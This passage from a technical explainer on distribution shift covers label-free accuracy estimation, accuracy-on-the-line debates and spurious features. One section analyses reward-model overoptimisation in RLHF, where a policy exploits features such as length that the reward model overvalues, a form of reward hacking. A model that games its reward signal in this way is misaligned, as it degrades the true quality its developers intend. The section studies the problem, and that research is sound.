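| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Seegmiller and Preum also quote the loss for user groups as 88%. The user groups, which they defined by when people first appeared and how often they wrote, had the most similar prompts. But the shifted copy lost almost as often between groups as between regions, so ranking the three kinds of shift by measured distance did not rank them by harm. Distance tracked harm better within a single kind of shift. As the time gap grew, MAUVE fell and losses rose. Prompts from Tokyo and California were unusually similar, with a MAUVE of 0.54, and a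 copy trained on Tokyo's prompts lost only 77% of its contests on California's.

The 44% for time is not comparable with the other two figures. In the time contests, the better-placed copy trained on prompts from all months up to the test month, so the two copies shared much of their source data. If one trains on months 0 to 2 and the other on months 0 to 5, half of the second copy's data comes from months the first also used. The shifted copy's net disadvantage was also small, since it lost 44% of the contests and won 37%. All three figures are loss rates, which measure how often an answer was worse, not how much worse.

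Win rates of 1 and 2% are surprisingly low for copies of the same base model that differ only in their fine-tuning prompts. Seegmiller and Preum used random samples as a baseline for the distances but not for the contests. A contest between copies trained on two random samples of the same prompts would help show whether something other than the shift contributed to the low win rates.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

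Since distances don't depend on the model, many methods use the model's outputs instead. One of the simplest sets a threshold on the model's confidence. Using familiar labelled data, the engineer picks the threshold so that the share of examples above it equals the model's accuracy. The share of new examples above the same threshold is the predicted accuracy on the new data. If a model is 90% accurate on familiar data and 70% of new examples exceed the threshold, the predicted accuracy is 70%.

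This fails when a strong cue reverses, because the model stays confident. Applying the method to the single-cue Gaussian example gives the following predictions:

| Cue strength a | True accuracy | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 93.8% |
| 0 | 67.3% | 86.4% |
| −0.5 | 32.7% | 86.4% |
| −1 | 9.0% | 93.8% |

The predicted accuracy is reasonable while the cue weakens slightly. Once the cue strongly favors the wrong label, the predicted accuracy rises again while the true accuracy collapses. This happens because the model's confidence depends on the size of its score, which is as large as when the cue strongly favored the right label.

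Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, found the same weakness in real networks. They tested ten label-free methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they calculated the rank correlation between a method's scores and the models' true accuracies, which is 1 if the method ranks the models perfectly and negative if it tends to reverse their order. The table gives the results of the four methods that did best overall. Besides the confidence threshold, they are:

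- **Invariance:** how often a prediction survives small alterations of the input.
- **Agreement:** how often different models give the same answer.
- **Label transport:** how far the predicted labels lie from the mix of labels in familiar data.

| Dataset | Confidence threshold | Invariance | Agreement | Label transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (corrupted photographs) | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
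| NICO++ (new backgrounds) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Waterbirds | 0.22 | −0.19 | 0.47 | −0.88 |
| CelebA (hair colour, linked to sex) | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.83 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.05 | −0.79 | −0.53 | −0.85 |

All four methods did well on NICO++, so changes of background alone are not the problem. In the last three datasets, an attribute such as background or sex is strongly correlated with the label, and the test set contains only the group that contradicts the correlation. In CelebA, that group is blond men, whom ordinary models tend to confidently classify as not blond.

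The design of the test may partly explain the negative scores for label transport. The Waterbirds test group contains only waterbirds, so a perfect model would answer "waterbird" every time. The method would wrongly count those answers as a sign of low accuracy because they are far from the training mix. To check whether single-label tests caused the other failures, Yu and colleagues applied five methods, including the other three in the table, to single categories of a dataset without a strong spurious correlation. The average rank correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79, which supports their view that spurious correlation plays a key role in the failures.

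Even a high rank correlation shows only that a method can rank models by accuracy, which is of limited use to someone who has a single model and wants to predict its accuracy. The invariance method also became less reliable as corruption became more severe, so it worked least well where the losses in accuracy were likely to be largest.

Guan and Zhou propose monitoring a single model with a confidence index, the average of 2|p − 0.5|, where p is the predicted probability of a tumour. The index is 0 if every prediction is 0.5 and 1 if every prediction is 0 or 1. It fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the hospital where AUC dropped and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 at the other, so in this study it was a better guide to the drop in AUC than the distances were.

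The confidence index would have given no useful warning about the detector of AI-generated text that Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*. They trained it on nine kinds of writing and tested it on a tenth, holding out each of the ten in turn. The detector was at least 95% confident in 99.4% of its predictions, so its index would be at least 0.89 out of 1. Only 69% of these confident predictions were correct, and it labelled 60.4% of the human-written texts as machine-generated with near certainty.

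Another approach is to reweight the old labelled examples until they resemble the new data, then measure the error on the reweighted set. This corrects only for differences that the model's representation captures. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, show that variables missing from the representation, such as who wrote or labelled a text, can make the estimate too optimistic. They bound the possible mistake by

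ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν.

Here σ is the typical error in predicting the model's loss from the representation, and ν grows as the weights become more uneven. C_Y and C_D measure how much the missing variables would add to the prediction of the loss and of the weights, and ρ measures how strongly these two contributions are correlated. Suppose the estimated error rate is 10%, σ is 0.3 and ν is 1.4. If C_Y and C_D are both 0.32 and ρ is 1, the bound is about 0.04, so the true error rate could be as high as about 14%. The analyst can estimate σ and ν from the data but has to guess the other three quantities by comparison with available variables.

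A small labelled sample avoids many of these problems. With 200 randomly chosen new examples, the standard error of an accuracy near 90% is about 2 percentage points. But a group making up 1% of the data would contribute only about two examples, so an engineer has to sample from each group deliberately to measure worst-group accuracy.

### When optimisation causes the shift

In all the cases so far, the new data change for reasons unrelated to the model's mistakes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training process causes the shift. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer. They then train a language model, called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model stays fixed while its inputs shift towards responses it overvalues.

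Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this affects the true reward. Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement and treated its scores as the true reward. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the smaller models using best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, and reinforcement learning, which updates the policy itself.

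They measured the size of the shift by the KL divergence from the initial policy. This is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses y from the optimised policy, where π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities of the response under the optimised and initial policies. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true reward closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

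R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constant α sets the initial gain, and β determines how quickly over-optimisation erodes it. Both depend on the reward model and its training data, and both differ between the two methods.

For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the formula gives:

| Samples n | KL divergence | d | Gain in true reward |
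|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5. Beyond this point, further selection raises the reward model's score but lowers the true reward. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it with an experiment up to n = 60,000, so it also predicted results that they hadn't used to choose it.

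The best-of-n curve falls ever more steeply after its peak when plotted against d, but when it is plotted against the KL divergence itself, the decline approaches a straight line with slope −β.

KL divergence has the same weakness as the other distances, because a policy can change in ways that affect neither reward. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the true reward and to over-optimise, so a safe KL limit for one method doesn't carry over to the other.

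The reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. However, a quadratic in d fit about as well as the curve, so the data are consistent with more than one formula.

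More preference data allow more optimisation, but the returns are small. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the limit on KL divergence. They derived this from a simplified model and then tested it with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation. It suggests raising K in step with log M. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M from 6.9 to 13.8, which doubles the useful KL limit but raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

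### Why the true reward falls

Random error in the reward model is not enough to explain the decline. If the model's score were the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise of the same variance, the true reward would keep rising, by half as much as the score. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise is of a different kind or another mechanism causes the decline.

The reward model could cause the decline by overvaluing a feature. Suppose responses vary in quality q and length l, which are independent with mean 0 and variance 1 under the initial policy. The true reward is (q + l)/2 − 0.2l², so extra length raises the reward at first and then lowers it. A linear reward model fitted to ordinary responses gives each feature a weight of ½ and leaves out the squared term, because l² is uncorrelated with l in those responses.

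Now optimise the policy as far as a KL limit of d² allows. The best use of this limit raises the averages of q and l by d each. The reward model's score rises by d, and the true reward changes by

d − 0.2d² = d(1 − 0.2d),

which is the curve in the table above. The weights of the reward model never change. They were right on average for ordinary responses, and they become wrong because the policy now writes responses far longer than ordinary ones.

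Some evidence suggests that real models extrapolate on length in this way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that smaller models, and models with a tighter KL limit, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting the training objective for length did not remove over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so length is probably not the only such feature.

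### Text-only shortcuts in reward models

Reward models that judge answers about images can learn subtler shortcuts. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained such models on three preference datasets and tested each on all three. The models picked the preferred answer 91.4% of the time on data from their own dataset, but 68.1% on data from the other two.

Reward models trained on the same data without the images were, on average, only 1.2 points less accurate on familiar data than those trained with them, although the task was meant to require looking at the picture. In one dataset, the bad answers were made by inserting false details into good ones, which often added descriptions irrelevant to the question. A model could therefore learn to reject irrelevant description without checking the image. The model trained on this dataset scored 100% on familiar data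 and as little as 47.8% elsewhere, slightly worse than guessing. Balancing the lengths of good and bad answers in the test sets lowered text-only accuracy only slightly, so length was not the main shortcut.

Li and colleagues estimated the shortcut's effect on the full models by dividing each unfamiliar test set according to whether the text-only model answered correctly. The full model was on average 39.5 points less accurate where the text-only model failed. This gap probably overstates the effect, because some of the examples the text-only model gets wrong will be badly labelled or hard for any model. But training that gave more weight to examples where the text-only model failed raised accuracy on the other datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%, which suggests that the shortcut caused a substantial part of the loss.

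These tests used fixed sets of answers and did not optimise a policy against the reward models, so they show that the shortcuts exist but do not measure how far a policy would exploit them.

### How far optimisation resembles ordinary drift

Optimising against a reward model shifts its inputs while the model stays fixed, so much of the earlier analysis applies. Here too, a feature that helps under small shifts can do harm under large ones.

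One difference between natural drift and optimisation is which features shift. When a hospital buys a new scanner, the change may affect features that the model ignores, as perhaps happened at the hospital where PathGen-CLIP lost no accuracy. Optimisation concentrates the shift on the features that the model weights most. In the example with quality and length, a third feature to which the reward model gave no weight would not change, because changing it would use up some of the KL limit without raising the score. A harmless result under natural drift is therefore weak evidence that a reward model will withstand optimisation.

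The loss also starts later than it does in a classifier, which usually begins to lose accuracy as soon as a cue it relies on weakens. Under optimisation, the true reward rises at first because the reward model is partly right. This early improvement can hide a growing gap between the true reward and the reward model's score. The score keeps rising even after the true reward starts to fall, so developers need fresh human judgements of the policy's current responses to find the turning point.

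## Deciding whether accuracy on familiar data can replace a shift test

An engineer choosing between several models usually has plenty of labelled data from familiar conditions but few labels from the conditions in which the model will be used. The simplest approach is to pick the model with the highest accuracy on the familiar data. This works if the models that do best on familiar data also do best on shifted data, even if all of them are less accurate there. Researchers disagree about how far engineers can rely on this pattern.

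### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) provide the strongest evidence in favour of replacing a shift test. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers, and plotted each model's accuracy on the training distribution against its accuracy on a shifted one. Both axes used the probit scale, which spreads out values near 100%. For many shifts the points fell close to a straight line, a pattern now called accuracy on the line. The table gives each line's R², which is 1 for a perfect fit.

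| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a re-collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same photographs with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera traps | New camera traps, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
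| Camera traps | New camera traps, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. Standard theory gives a much weaker guarantee, that the gap between the two accuracies is at most some distance between the distributions. At a distance of 0.1, a model with 95% ID accuracy could therefore score anywhere from 85% to 100% under the shift.

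Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. On Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95% ID accuracy scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% on images from a new hospital. On CIFAR-10 with ordinary Gaussian noise, R² was only 0.44. Pretraining sometimes put models on a different line, as it did for the camera traps, so ID accuracy may not be a fair way to compare a pretrained model with one trained from scratch.

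Even with a high R², accuracy on familiar data may not be enough to choose between two close candidates. Suppose the models' OOD accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the probit scale. With an R² of 0.99, a typical model lies 0.05 from the fitted line, or about 1 percentage point if its accuracy is near 90%. With an R² of 0.536, the typical distance is 0.34, or a range of roughly 83 to 95% around that same accuracy.

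Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned pretrained models on a variety of datasets and found that OOD accuracy rose linearly with ID accuracy on only some of them. On the others, according to Teney and colleagues, models had similar ID but different OOD accuracy, all failed under the shift, or showed no clear trend. But Wenzel and colleagues never saw models with higher ID accuracy do systematically worse under shift, and they advised practitioners to focus on reducing ID error. This advice is sensible if such a trade-off never occurs, because choosing by ID accuracy is then at worst as good as choosing at random.

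### Why a line can appear

Miller and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simple Gaussian model. The two classes are clouds of points in d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. The shift multiplies μ by α, adds a displacement of length β in a random direction, and multiplies σ by γ. For a linear classifier, this gives

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/γσ) · cos φ,

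where φ is the angle between the classifier's weights and the random displacement. In high dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular. With 100,000 dimensions, as in one of their simulations, cos φ is typically about 0.003. The last term nearly vanishes, and every classifier falls on a line with slope α/γ. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, for example, a model with 95% ID accuracy scores about 87.5% under the shift.

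The argument holds only if the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the models have learned. Miller and colleagues point out that the line can break down if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction. A spurious cue can break it without an adversary, because the models have learned to use the cue and the shift changes it.

Mania and Sra (2020) explain the line without assuming Gaussian data. They assume instead that each example is about as likely to occur after the shift as before, and that a weaker model is seldom right where a stronger one is wrong. If model A alone is right on 50 of 1,000 familiar examples and model B alone is right on 5, A leads by 4.5 percentage points. A will keep its lead if the shift leaves those proportions about the same.

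Now suppose that A's lead comes from relying on the background in Waterbirds. The 50 examples that only A classifies correctly have the usual background, and the 5 that only B classifies correctly have the unusual one. If unusual backgrounds rise from 5% to 50% of the test set and usual ones fall from 95% to 50%, the 5 examples become 50 and the 50 become about 26. The first condition no longer holds, and B leads by 2.4 points.

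### How a cue reverses the order

In the single-cue Gaussian example, the trend can rise or fall depending on the size of the shift. So far, the model in this example has computed the score c + 4s. The table compares models that compute c + ws, where w is the weight on the cue. The cue's strength under the shift is a.

| Cue weight w | ID accuracy | a = 0.5 | a = 0 | a = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
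| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 1 | 96.3% | 91.0% | 81.4% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 98.3% | 92.1% | 76.0% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 98.7% | 91.0% | 67.3% | 9.0% |

OOD accuracy is highest when w = 4a. At a = 0.5, it therefore rises with ID accuracy at first and then falls slightly, and the model with the best ID accuracy is only about 1 point below the best OOD accuracy. When the cue is uninformative (a = 0) or reversed (a < 0), every increase in w raises ID accuracy and lowers OOD accuracy. The model with the best ID accuracy is then 17 points below the best OOD accuracy at a = 0 and 75 points below it at a = −1.

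Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) make a similar point with a regression in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. The target is the sum of a causal feature's effect, the effect of several non-causal features multiplied by s, and noise. They trained both models with s = 1. The model using all the features did better than the one using only the causal feature when s stayed at 1, and worse when s became −1.

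If the causal and non-causal features are independent and have mean zero, we can calculate when the two models have equal error. Let B be the variance that the non-causal features contribute in training, and s the fraction of their effect that remains after the shift. Beyond the unavoidable noise, the squared error is (1 − s)²B for the model with all features and s²B for the causal model, so the two are equal at s = ½. The causal model is better only if the non-causal features lose more than half of their effect.

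Machlanski and colleagues use this to interpret a 2024 study by Nastl and Hardt, in which models using all features consistently beat models using only causal features on real tabular data. In the datasets with the largest gaps, many non-causal features had hardly shifted, while several supposedly causal ones had shifted a lot. The result is good evidence for using every feature under shifts like those, but little evidence about a shift that reverses a cue's correlation with the label.

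### A trade-off on Camelyon17

Teney and colleagues looked for a trade-off among real models, using the tissue images that Miller and colleagues had listed as an exception. They started with ten DenseNet-121 networks that the dataset's creators had trained with different random seeds. They froze all but the last layer of each network, then retrained that layer from ten random starting points for 1 to 10 passes through the data (epochs). This gave 1,000 ordinary ERM models.

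They also trained 24,000 models with a method that makes classifiers differ from one another. It trains 24 last layers at a time and minimises

classification loss + 10 × (sum of gradient overlaps between pairs of classifiers).

The gradient of a classifier's score shows which features the score is most sensitive to. Two classifiers that respond to the same features have a large overlap, so the second term pushes them towards different features.

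Among ERM models built on the same pretrained network but trained for different numbers of epochs, those with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. This pattern was sometimes hard to see because the models covered a narrow range of ID accuracy. It was much clearer among the models trained to differ, which covered a wider range. For some of the networks, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell, as in the Gaussian example at a = 0.5.

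They found inverse patterns, to varying extents, on four of five further datasets. For these they trained complete models with well-known methods, using ten seeds for each and recording both accuracies after every epoch. On Waterbirds and on a dataset of research papers from different years, ID accuracy was a poor guide to which method was best and when to stop training.

The severity of the shift may also matter. In another group's earlier published results, Teney and colleagues found an inverse relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy under shift on three tests of natural-language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). The correlation was positive on that other group's question-answering tests, which involved milder shifts.

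These experiments show that the trade-off exists on real data but, as Teney and colleagues acknowledge, not how common it is. The 25,000 models on Camelyon17 all derive from ten networks. The trade-off is also not a fixed property of the task, because methods that use extra knowledge about the images exceed both the best ID and the best OOD accuracy in these experiments.

### How selecting by ID accuracy hides the trade-off

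Teney and colleagues then showed how a study could miss the pattern. When they plotted only the ERM models trained for 10 epochs, with all ten networks together, the falling lines disappeared. The plot instead showed a vertical band of models with similar ID accuracy and very different OOD accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues had reported the same kind of band.

Many studies narrow the range further by discarding every model whose ID accuracy is below the maximum. In the Gaussian table, a researcher who keeps only models within 1 point of the best ID accuracy is left with w = 2 and w = 4, which score 24.0% and 9.0% under the reversed cue. The researcher has discarded the core-only model, which scores 84.1%, and so may conclude that no model can withstand the shift.

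Teney and colleagues criticise the 2023 benchmark Spawrious for how it compared ID and OOD performance. Every method was tuned for ID accuracy and reached 98 to 99%, and the reported result was no correlation between the two. With so little variation in ID accuracy, a correlation would have been hard to detect.

Pooling models can also hide a trade-off. If one architecture is better than another on both kinds of data, the combined plot will slope upwards even if longer training makes each of them worse under shift. An engineer deciding when to stop training needs the curve for a single run, which the combined plot doesn't show.

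### Noisy labels

A model that fits mistakes in its training labels can also depart from the usual linear relation between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. In *Accuracy on the Wrong Line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) find that noisy data and nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task, can be enough to make the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy negative. They prove a lower bound on a linear classifier's OOD error under certain conditions on the noise and nuisance features.

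To fit a wrong label, a model has to distinguish that example from similar ones that are labelled correctly. The core feature predicts the right label, so the model puts weight on nuisance features instead. This extra weight causes few errors on familiar data if those features vary little there, but it can cause many if they vary more after a shift.

Sanyal and colleagues find that more data may make the problem worse. If 5% of labels are wrong, a training set of 10,000 examples contains 500 mistakes and one of 100,000 contains 5,000. A model trained to fit every label can learn the core feature better from the larger set, which raises its ID accuracy, while also memorising ten times as many mistakes. Choosing between checkpoints by ID accuracy is therefore risky once the model has begun to fit the mislabelled examples.

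### Whether the benchmarks contain the right shifts

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) accept that the line is common but argue that most popular benchmarks lack the kind of shift that would make spurious features harmful. A model that relies on such features can do well on such a benchmark, so its score is not evidence that it is robust to them.

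They derive conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on spurious features. In an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo explain in words that the shift must reverse the relation between the non-causal features and the label, or make it noisy enough.

For the single-cue Gaussian example, this can be written as an inequality. Suppose that, under the shift, the core feature adds m to the average score of a +1 example and v to the variance, while the cue adds m′ and v′. The model that uses the cue is then less accurate than one that uses only the core feature if

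m′/m < √(1 + v′/v) − 1.

A reversed cue makes m′ negative and always satisfies this condition. A cue that still points the right way satisfies it only if it is weak or noisy enough. In the example, with w = 4, the cue's strength has to fall below 0.31 or, at full strength, its noise variance has to rise from 0.25 to more than 1.5. On a test set with a smaller change, a model would score better by relying on the cue.

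Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a collection of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment. A model that relies on the tube to detect a collapsed lung could miss patients who have not yet been treated. Testing it at a second hospital might not reveal this, because treated patients there have tubes too. The test would need X-rays of untreated patients.

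Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues show that accuracy on the line disappears when their conditions hold. They audited leading benchmarks, found that most still display the line, and concluded that those benchmarks are unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious correlations. The absence of a line does not show that a benchmark is suitable, because the line can also disappear for other reasons, as it did when Miller and colleagues added Gaussian noise.

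If most benchmarks built from real data show the line, perhaps most real shifts do too. The audit doesn't refute this argument for relying on ID accuracy. It shows that these benchmarks can't be used to determine whether a model would stay accurate when a cue reverses, but it doesn't measure how often cues reverse in practice. A team might reasonably rely on the line if it expects another ordinary change of camera, but should not if it expects untreated patients.

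### Searching for examples that reverse the trend

Models with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy can be more accurate on a shifted benchmark overall but do worse on some of its examples. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed an algorithm called OODSelect to find such examples. It takes hundreds or thousands of models trained on the same familiar data and records each model's ID accuracy and which shifted examples it classifies correctly.

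The algorithm then gives every shifted example j a selection weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and calculates each model's accuracy on the weighted examples. It adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimise

corr(ID accuracy, accuracy on the selected examples) + λ(S − Σ sⱼ)²,

where the correlation is taken across models, on the probit scale. The second term keeps the size of the selection close to a chosen number S. Running the search for different values of S shows how large a subset can become before the correlation stops being negative.

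Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models to choose the examples, 20% to tune the search settings, and the remaining 20% to calculate the final correlation. They compared the chosen examples with random subsets of the same size and with the examples that the models most often got wrong.

| Shifted test set | Size of subset | Whole set | OODSelect | Random | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
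| Chest X-rays | 10,000 of 71,433 | 0.85 | −0.99 | 0.84 | −0.37 |
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 of 71,433 | 0.85 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Online comments | 25,000 of 52,823 | 0.98 | −0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Camera traps | 1,500 of 6,122 | 0.89 | −0.40 | 0.90 | −0.22 |
| VLCS (everyday photographs) | 800 of 2,656 | 0.95 | −0.33 | 0.94 | −0.23 |
| PACS (sketches of objects) | 250 of 3,929 | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.19 |

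The X-ray models classified images by whether they showed any abnormality. They trained on four collections, and the shifted images came from a fifth. Elsewhere, Salaudeen and colleagues report correlations for this case of 0.86 on the whole set and −0.60, rather than −0.46, on the 55,000 images. The difference between the two negative values is within the sampling error. At 60,000 images the correlation is close to zero.

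These results also help explain the disagreement over Camelyon17. Across 944 models, the overall correlation was 0.99 at one unfamiliar hospital and 0.80 at another, which seems to contradict Teney and colleagues. But the rank correlations, which are less sensitive to extreme models, were only 0.81 and 0.48. A varied collection that includes some weak models can show a strong positive trend even when the order among the best models, which an engineer has to choose between, is unreliable or reversed.

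### Whether the search creates the reversal

Testing on separate models mostly answers the objection that an algorithm searching for reversals will find them by chance. With 1,800 models and 71,433 images, some images will favour weaker models by accident, but accidents in one group of models should not recur in another. The reversal also persisted when the two groups came from different architecture families, although its strength changed. The random subsets rule out the simpler explanation that any smaller sample would have lost the trend.

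The comparison with the hardest examples is less convincing. Salaudeen and colleagues included it to show that the selected examples are not merely difficult or mislabelled. For up to 1,000 X-rays, the correlation on the hardest examples is exactly 0.00, probably because every model gets all of them wrong, which leaves no variation to correlate. With 7,500 X-rays it is −0.44, so hard examples can also reverse the trend, though much less strongly than the selected examples (−0.98). On VLCS, the difference between −0.33 and −0.23 is smaller than the standard error of either figure.

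Mislabelled images could still contribute to the reversal. If an X-ray has the wrong label, a better model is more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong. A few thousand such X-rays, combined with many images that every model gets right, could produce a negative correlation on a large subset. But wrong labels should also have penalised the better vision-language models that were not trained for the task, and the correlation among those models on the selected X-rays was 0.94. This is weak evidence against mislabelling, because images that are easy for the trained models may not be easy for the vision-language models.

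The size of a subset can also exaggerate the harm. Suppose that from the worst model to the best, accuracy rises by 20 points on 30% of the images and falls by 2 points on the other 70%. Overall accuracy rises by 4.6 points, so the best model is still the right choice on average. But OODSelect could still report a strong negative correlation on the 70% of images where accuracy falls by only 2 points. A user therefore needs to know the size of the accuracy change as well as the correlation.

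These controls hold out models but reuse the same images, so they don't show that the same kind of image would reverse the trend in a new sample. The X-ray subset appears not to be arbitrary, because it differs from the full set in sex, race and the presence of support devices, and one category of pleural condition appears in 68% of it, against 61% overall. But none of these differences reveals which feature caused the models' errors. A stronger test would use half of the images to define the subset by such attributes, then check for the reversal in the other half.

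In the abstract of their conference paper, Salaudeen and colleagues claim only that the positive correlation "can be" an artifact of aggregation. Their evidence supports this better than the "often" in their preprint. For the X-rays and the comments, they make a good case that a positive average hides a negative correlation in part of the data. On PACS, the negative correlation was weak and limited to a small part of the data.

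### When ID accuracy is enough

ID accuracy is enough to choose a model if past shifts of the same kind have preserved the ranking of similar candidates in every group that matters, and if nobody expects a cue the models rely on to fail in a new way. An engineer should check the first condition before relying on it. For example, a hospital network preparing for a sixth site could leave out each of its five existing sites in turn, train the candidates on the other four, and test them on the one left out.

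The most useful result of this check is the regret, which is the highest OOD accuracy among the candidates minus the OOD accuracy of the candidate with the highest ID accuracy. In the Gaussian table, the regret is 1 point at a = 0.5 and 75 points at a = −1. Regret directly measures the OOD accuracy lost by choosing on ID accuracy, whereas a correlation can be high because of weak models that nobody would deploy. The comparison should include earlier checkpoints and models with less than the best ID accuracy, or it will repeat the selection that Teney and colleagues criticise.

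Accuracy at previous sites can't show the effect of a change that occurred at none of them. If the engineer knows of a cue that could disappear or reverse, such as the chest tube, the test needs labelled examples in which it does. Methods that estimate accuracy without labels are a poor substitute, since Yu and colleagues found that they fail when the cue is strongly correlated with the label.

The number of labels needed depends on how close the candidate models are. If exactly one of two models is right on 10% of examples and their accuracy differs by 5 points, about 160 randomly chosen examples make the difference twice its standard error. If exactly one is right on 5% and their accuracy differs by 1 point, it takes about 2,000. Each important group needs its own sample of this size.

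Without such evidence, an engineer can still use ID accuracy to reject models that are too inaccurate for the job even under familiar conditions. The threshold should be the lowest accuracy acceptable for the job, not a fixed distance below the best candidate's accuracy. In the Gaussian example, rejecting every model more than 10 points below the best would discard the only one unaffected when the cue reverses.

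## Finding the spurious features a model uses

Engineers have to identify a cue before they can test how a model behaves when that cue fails. If they have a record of each example's attributes, such as its background, they only need to count errors by attribute. If they merely suspect a cue, they can edit it, and if they have data from several sources, they can compare the sources. Otherwise, they have to search the model's errors or its internal workings.

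### Attribute labels

If the test data come with attribute labels, the engineer can read the worst-group accuracy from a table with a row for every combination of label and attribute. Suppose a model looks for collapsed lungs in 4,000 chest X-rays, and someone has recorded which patients have a chest tube:

| Group | X-rays | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collapse, no tube | 3,400 | 3,366 | 99% |
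| Collapse, tube | 450 | 441 | 98% |
| No collapse, tube | 100 | 55 | 55% |
| Collapse, no tube | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All | 4,000 | 3,882 | 97% |

The model misses 60% of the collapsed lungs in patients without a tube, who are still waiting for treatment. Splitting the data by one variable at a time would not reveal this. Accuracy is 92% for patients with a collapsed lung and 98% for patients without one, and 90% for patients with a tube and 98% for those without.

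A low figure does not prove that the cue caused the errors. For example, untreated collapses might be smaller and harder to see. But in the other weak group, where a tube is present without a collapse, the model also tends to report a collapse, which makes the tube a likelier cause.

Estimates from small groups are also noisy. With 50 X-rays, the standard error of the 40% is about 7 points. The lowest measured accuracy among many groups is also, on average, below the true accuracy of the worst group. If a model is 90% accurate in each of 20 groups of 50 examples, the lowest measured accuracy will typically be about 81%.

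Each added two-valued attribute doubles the number of groups, so a table can cover only a few cues. UrbanCars, a set of car pictures, has two cues, the background and a nearby object, that both tend to match the type of car. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) evaluated 194 models that link images and text. When only model size varied, larger models gained 2.6% on ImageNet on average but lost 4.2% in worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars.

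### A suspected cue

An engineer can test directly whether a suspected cue affects a model's answers by changing only that cue and counting how often the answers change.

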